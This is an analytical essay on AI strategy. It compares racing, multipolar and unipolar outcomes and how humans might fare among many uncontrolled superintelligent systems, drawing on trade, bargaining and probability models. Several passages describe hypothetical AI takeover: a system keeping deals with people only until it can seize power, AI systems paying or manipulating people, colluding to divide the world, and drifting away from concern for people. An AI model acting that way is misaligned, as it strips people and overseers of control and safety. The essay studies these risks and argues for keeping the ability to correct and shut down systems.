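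Winning a race between countries may be just as dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its owner might lose control of a system stronger than any army. And if the system obeyed, the few people in command of it could overpower their own country's courts, parliament and voters. A state with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each danger, once it had avoided the previous ones, would have about a 51 per cent chance of avoiding all three.

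A state might understand all this and still race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, building is the rational choice. But if China reasoned the same way and both built one, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 per cent, assuming each faced an independent 10 per cent risk.

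Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, a state would do better to race whatever the other did, as in Herd's prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a state would gain by racing alone.

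Restraint also depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be large and distinctive enough for inspectors to recognize. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make inspection much harder. They also doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

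*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people underestimate the dangers of a single centre of power. Competition to run an all-powerful organization would favour ruthless people, and the organization's values might become permanent. Fewer outsiders would look for deception by its AI systems, and the prospect of one group taking over could provoke a first strike. The essay accepts that with several centres of power, dangerous technology would spread and the centres might fail to cooperate. It suggests giving people AI assistants that find and negotiate agreements for them, and that can check one another's code to see whether they will keep their promises.

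The same ability could help misaligned systems make deals against people, so the proposal depends on people keeping control of the assistants. The essay doesn't estimate how large any of the risks are. It claims only that a world with several centres of power deserves more attention, and it makes a good case for that.

### More owners or more systems

In the debate over merging projects, the number of owners and the number of systems change together, but they can vary separately. One government could own a hundred different systems, which might catch one another's errors but would all obey an order to crush the opposition. A hundred companies could instead run copies of the same model, which would spread power more widely, but every copy would have the same faults.

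Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt a single project's models and compete to sell their versions. Customers would have more choice, but the companies would not be fully independent owners, because the project could still withdraw the underlying model or secretly change it.

| Danger from obedient systems | With more owners | With more systems but the same owners |
|---|---|---|
| War between owners | Rises, with more possible attackers and more false alarms | Changes little unless one side gains an advantage |
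| Neglect of safety in a race | Rises in the race model, unless owners can agree to slow down | Changes little, as the owners face the same rivals |
| Seizure of power | Falls only if the others can stop an attempt | Changes little, because every system obeys the same people |
| Use of a weapon that nobody can defend against | Rises, because any one owner could use it | Changes little unless more people gain access |
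| Gradual loss of influence | Competitive pressure rises, but people have more alternatives | Rises if the extra systems replace people |

Most of these dangers are reasons to have few owners, but the risk of tyranny is the main reason to have more than one. A few governments, each with several different systems, might restrain one another while keeping the number of possible attackers low. Everyone else would then depend on governments that most of them could not vote out.

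## How people would fare among many uncontrolled systems

If oversight fails, or nobody attempts it, several comparable AI systems could end up pursuing their own aims. Their owners couldn't misuse them, because the systems wouldn't obey, but governments and companies would be as powerless over them as everyone else. Some of the systems might still be aligned, but the others could harm people without being hostile, because people use land, energy and materials that those systems might use for their own aims.

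### Choosing sides

If people became junior partners in a coalition, like the small states in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison, they would matter most when the AI systems were evenly divided.

Suppose ten equal systems hold 99 per cent of all power, people hold the other 1 per cent, and any coalition with more than half gets its way. If the systems split five against five, people decide the outcome, so both sides have a reason to offer them something. If each system picks a side at random, an even split happens about 25 per cent of the time with ten systems and about 8 per cent with a hundred. It never happens with nine, because one side always has a majority without human help. Copies of one model that always took the same side wouldn't need people either.

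Even this may overstate how well people would fare. A small state has the same kinds of diplomats and weapons as a large one, only fewer of them, whereas people might not even understand what superintelligent systems were negotiating about. The argument works better for aligned systems, which would defend people without wanting anything in return. But people's safety would then depend mostly on the number and strength of these systems, and very little on human diplomacy.

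### Trading with a stronger system

Trade might protect people even if no system cared about them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the system has to buy it or steal it. Thompson then weakens humanity's position in four steps.

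At first, governments can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the system's electricity or computing power. If that threat is credible, the system buys its zinc instead of stealing it. But if punishing a theft would hurt people more than the theft itself, they will put up with it, and the system will steal. This step still assumes a good deal of human control.

In the second step, the system is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas, and people can move there with part of their zinc production. The local system can take everything at once, or take less each year so that people stay. Let S be its gain from taking everything, T its yearly gain from taking only part, and s its yearly gain after people have fled. Let δ be how much it values next year's zinc relative to this year's. Restraint pays if:

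T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the system holds back as long as it values next year's zinc at least two thirds as much as this year's. This protection also fails if people can't leave or if the rivals collude. It depends on the rivals stealing less, because people would gain nothing by moving if every system took everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might steal less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent.

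In the third step, a single dominant system has no rivals but still has a reason to leave people something, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. The same formula applies, with s now standing for what the system can take from a ruined population. Thompson expects a system that can back itself up indefinitely to be very patient, and so to tax people instead of robbing them. Some researchers have proposed building AI with only short-term aims, to make it less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful system without patience would take everything immediately.

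In the last step, the system has no long-term stake in people and only one chance to take from them. People can respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. A system that wants more zinc then has to pay for it in advance. If trade is worth 50 to the system and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay if it values zinc delivered later at 60 per cent or more of its value now. If it is less patient, it ignores people, and they stay poor. This response requires everyone to hold back production together, which is possible in the model only because humanity is treated as a single player.

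Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system, people can't leave, and the system is short-sighted. But the third step also assumes that people are worth keeping, because T is larger than s. Suppose the system could take everything and use the land and energy to run machines that produced 50 a year, while leaving people in place would bring it only 40. Then no amount of patience would make restraint worthwhile. A patient system might even be more dangerous, because it would be more willing to accept initial losses to replace people.

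Thompson argues that even a system better than people at everything might leave simple work to them so that it could use its computing power for harder problems. Economists call this comparative advantage. It implies that people could always produce something useful, but their work might still be worth less than the resources needed to keep them alive.

The model's standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low. Thompson says that a patient system might enslave people, and would then feed, treat and educate them if that made them more productive. By Carlsmith's definition, this would still be an existential catastrophe. And because the third step needs only one system, much of the hope from trade also applies to a single uncontrolled system, and having many helps only if people can move between them.

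### Bargaining without power

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are much less hopeful about bargains. They argue that agreements between people generally last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but that peace becomes unstable if one finds a way to attack without being harmed in return. In their view, an AI system that wanted to preserve itself might make a deal with people while it was weak, but would probably keep it only until it could take over.

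They accept that mutual benefit can restrain the stronger side, as when a predator depends on its prey. But they think AI is more like an invasive species, because developers design it to do the work that people do now. An invader that outcompetes a native species doesn't need to keep that species alive.

The disagreement with Thompson is largely about how long AI systems would need human labour. If robots were still poor at physical work, even a very intelligent system would need people to run mines and power stations. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a system could get people's help in the meantime by paying or manipulating them. People would then have real bargaining power, but they might be building the machines that would end it. Several rival systems might pay more for that help, which would make people richer for a while but could also end their bargaining power sooner.

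### Systems that influence one another

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), at King's College London and elsewhere, argue in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* that perfect alignment is impossible, so people should rely on variety among AI systems. They propose an ecosystem of AIs with different, partly human-friendly aims, in which no system dominates and each can restrain the others. *PNAS Nexus* published a later version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, in April 2026.

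The proof in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) assumes that any generally intelligent system must be computationally universal, meaning that it could in principle run any program. Alan Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The researchers imagine an AI agent that runs another program internally and settles on a steady answer only if that program stops. A method that could always tell whether such agents settle would also solve Turing's problem, so no such method exists. They also argue from Kurt Gödel's work that any set of rules for controlling the agent would be incomplete, and they cite similar earlier results on whether an AI system would cause harm and whether people could contain it.

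These results rule out a test that works for every program, but they don't stop engineers from proving that a particular program is safe or from designing programs that are easy to check. A program can also be unpredictable without being misaligned, as when a chess program always plays to win but makes moves that surprise its designers. According to the preprint, the same proof makes steering an AI impossible, which would undermine the plan for systems to steer one another. The claim in the published abstract is only of "soft controllability", or some influence without full control.

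Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also argue that if the systems' aims are unrelated, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. In the simple model, this amounts to assuming that r is 0 and that one harmless system is enough to save everybody, and neither assumption follows from the proof.

The researchers ran debates between language models on ten topics, including euthanasia and the exploitation of nature. In one set, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude. In another, two open models (models whose weights anyone can download) tried to provoke other open models, one with aggressive arguments and the other with extreme proposals. The researchers looked for changes of opinion with an index that weighted meaning at 40 per cent, and complexity and emotional tone at 30 per cent each.

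The commercial models rarely changed their opinions. The open models changed theirs more often and expressed a wider range of views. At the peak, their comments formed more than twelve clusters of similar comments, compared with five for the commercial models. The researchers take this as evidence that open models make a more resilient ecosystem.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the open models faced two AI provocateurs and the commercial ones faced one human. A change of tone could also count towards a change of opinion. The debates were short, with at most 50 comments each, according to the published paper's *Supplementary Information*. They showed what models wrote, not what they would do with money or weapons.

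However, a harmful system might win over easily influenced systems before they could restrain it. In the debates, two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. That is plausible, but the debates mainly tested whether provocateurs could move models towards extreme views, which is a different task from correcting a harmful model.

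### War or agreement

Even aligned systems could fail to protect people from the kind of lasting war that worries Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. AI systems could keep fighting as long as they had electricity and working computers, while people would also need clean water, crops and hospitals.

The systems could avoid war by dividing the world between them. In one branch of *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, the leading American system forms a coalition with its Chinese rival to do this. Such a deal would spare people the fighting, but it could also end the rivalry that gave the systems a reason to bid for human support. The systems could also agree not to accept people who fled from one to the other. People without an advocate would do best if the systems kept competing for their support but never fought.

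An agreement among the systems would look much better for people if one of the systems were aligned. Suppose ten systems divided the world's resources equally and one of them was aligned. People could then live on a tenth of the resources, which might be plenty. A single system with a ten per cent chance of being aligned would give people the same share on average, but they would have a ten per cent chance of getting everything and a ninety per cent chance of getting nothing. Most people would surely prefer the certain tenth, if the other nine systems kept to the agreement.

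### Competition and drift

An agreement might not last if the aligned systems became weaker. Bengio and colleagues, citing the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argue that competition between companies and between countries already selects for more autonomous and therefore more dangerous AI. Among uncontrolled systems, selection could also favour those that devoted no resources to people, because they would have more left for computers, factories and weapons.

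How quickly the aligned systems' share of resources shrank would depend on how much caring for people slowed their growth. Suppose aligned systems start with 90 per cent of all resources and the other systems' resources grow by 10 per cent a year. If caring for people reduces the aligned systems' growth to 9 per cent, they keep a majority for about 240 years. If it reduces their growth to 5 per cent, they lose it after about 47. The resources available to people would still be growing in both cases, so a smaller share wouldn't necessarily make them poorer. The danger would come when growth stopped, or when the other systems became strong enough to take the aligned systems' resources.

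Systems that kept learning from one another might also gradually change their goals without any selection. Most random changes would lead away from concern for people, because far more possible goals leave people out than include them. If each aligned system had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its concern for people and never regained it, a group that started 90 per cent aligned would be less than half aligned after about 59 years. A single uncontrolled system could drift too, but it wouldn't be competing with rivals that gained an advantage by caring less about people.

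A good start may also not be enough, for a reason unrelated to any system's aims. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that researchers usually treat alignment as a property of individual systems, whereas much of the harm is likely to come from interactions among people and machines. For example, two systems that both aimed to protect people might mistake each other's defences for preparations to attack.

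### When many would be safer than one

Whether many uncontrolled systems are safer than one depends on three things: how likely each is to be aligned, how alike they are, and how likely they are to fight a war that people wouldn't survive. Let a be the chance that each system is aligned, A the chance that enough of them are aligned to protect people, and w the chance of such a war. If war is equally likely whether or not the systems are aligned, many systems are safer than one when:

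(1 − w) × A > a

The next table gives the highest chance of war at which ten uncontrolled systems would still be safer than one. r is again the correlation between the systems, this time in whether they are aligned. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance that each system is aligned | Aligned systems needed | Highest chance of war if r = 0 | Highest chance of war if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
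| 0.1 | 1 | 85% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 5 | Never safer | Never safer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 or 5 | 10% | 5% |

The case for many systems is strongest when alignment is unlikely and a single aligned system could protect everybody. People then have little to lose by adding systems, even if war is quite likely. If alignment is unlikely and protection requires five aligned systems, adding systems makes things worse even without a war. If each system is very likely to be aligned, a single system is already fairly safe, so a small risk of war is enough to make ten systems worse than one.

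Similarity lowers every threshold in the table. If r were 1, any risk of war would make ten systems more dangerous than one.

The risk of war could also rise quickly with the number of systems. If each of the 45 pairs among ten systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a ruinous war, the chance of at least one such war would be 36 per cent. When each system has an even chance of being aligned and one aligned system is enough, ten systems with this risk of war would be safer than one if their alignment were independent, but not if its correlation across systems (r) were 0.5.

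Trade would be a reason to prefer many systems to one only if it worked better with many. If misaligned systems were equally likely to spare people in either case, trade would reduce the danger in both and make the choice between them less important.

### What oversight adds

People who can still correct AI systems don't have to rely on enough of them being aligned from the start. Suppose each of ten systems would have a 0.9 chance of going rogue without oversight, and people find and correct 80 per cent of the dangerous ones in time. Each system's chance of going rogue then falls to 0.18. With r at 0.5 and a tipping number of six, the chance of catastrophe falls from 0.95 to about 0.09, a much larger reduction than people could expect from adding uncontrolled systems.

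Being able to shut systems down helps with dangers that alignment at the start can't prevent. People could stop two systems that were about to fight, or retire one whose aims had drifted, before competition made it stronger. They could also switch off a system on suspicion alone and examine it. If the system were uncontrolled, others might not act against it until it had done visible damage, and perhaps only another AI system could act.

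Shutdown also gives people time to learn. Much of the alignment research from before today's language models doesn't obviously apply to them, and developers found workable methods by testing approaches on one model after another. That process only works if people survive each failure and can change the next system. People might learn just as much about what goes wrong from uncontrolled systems, but they couldn't use the lessons to repair those systems.

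Control also brings back the danger that the owners will cause a catastrophe. In the example with an 80 per cent correction rate, ten controlled systems are safer than ten uncontrolled ones unless the chance of this, h, is above about 94 per cent. If one aligned system could protect everybody, the threshold is about 59 per cent. But if each system had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned without oversight, the threshold would be only about 4 per cent, before allowing for war between the uncontrolled systems.

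Someone who trusted AI alignment and deeply distrusted governments and companies could therefore reasonably prefer to leave the systems uncontrolled. But that trust would need evidence, which people would have to gather by inspecting and testing the systems while they still could. If the evidence later proved wrong, they could not take back control.
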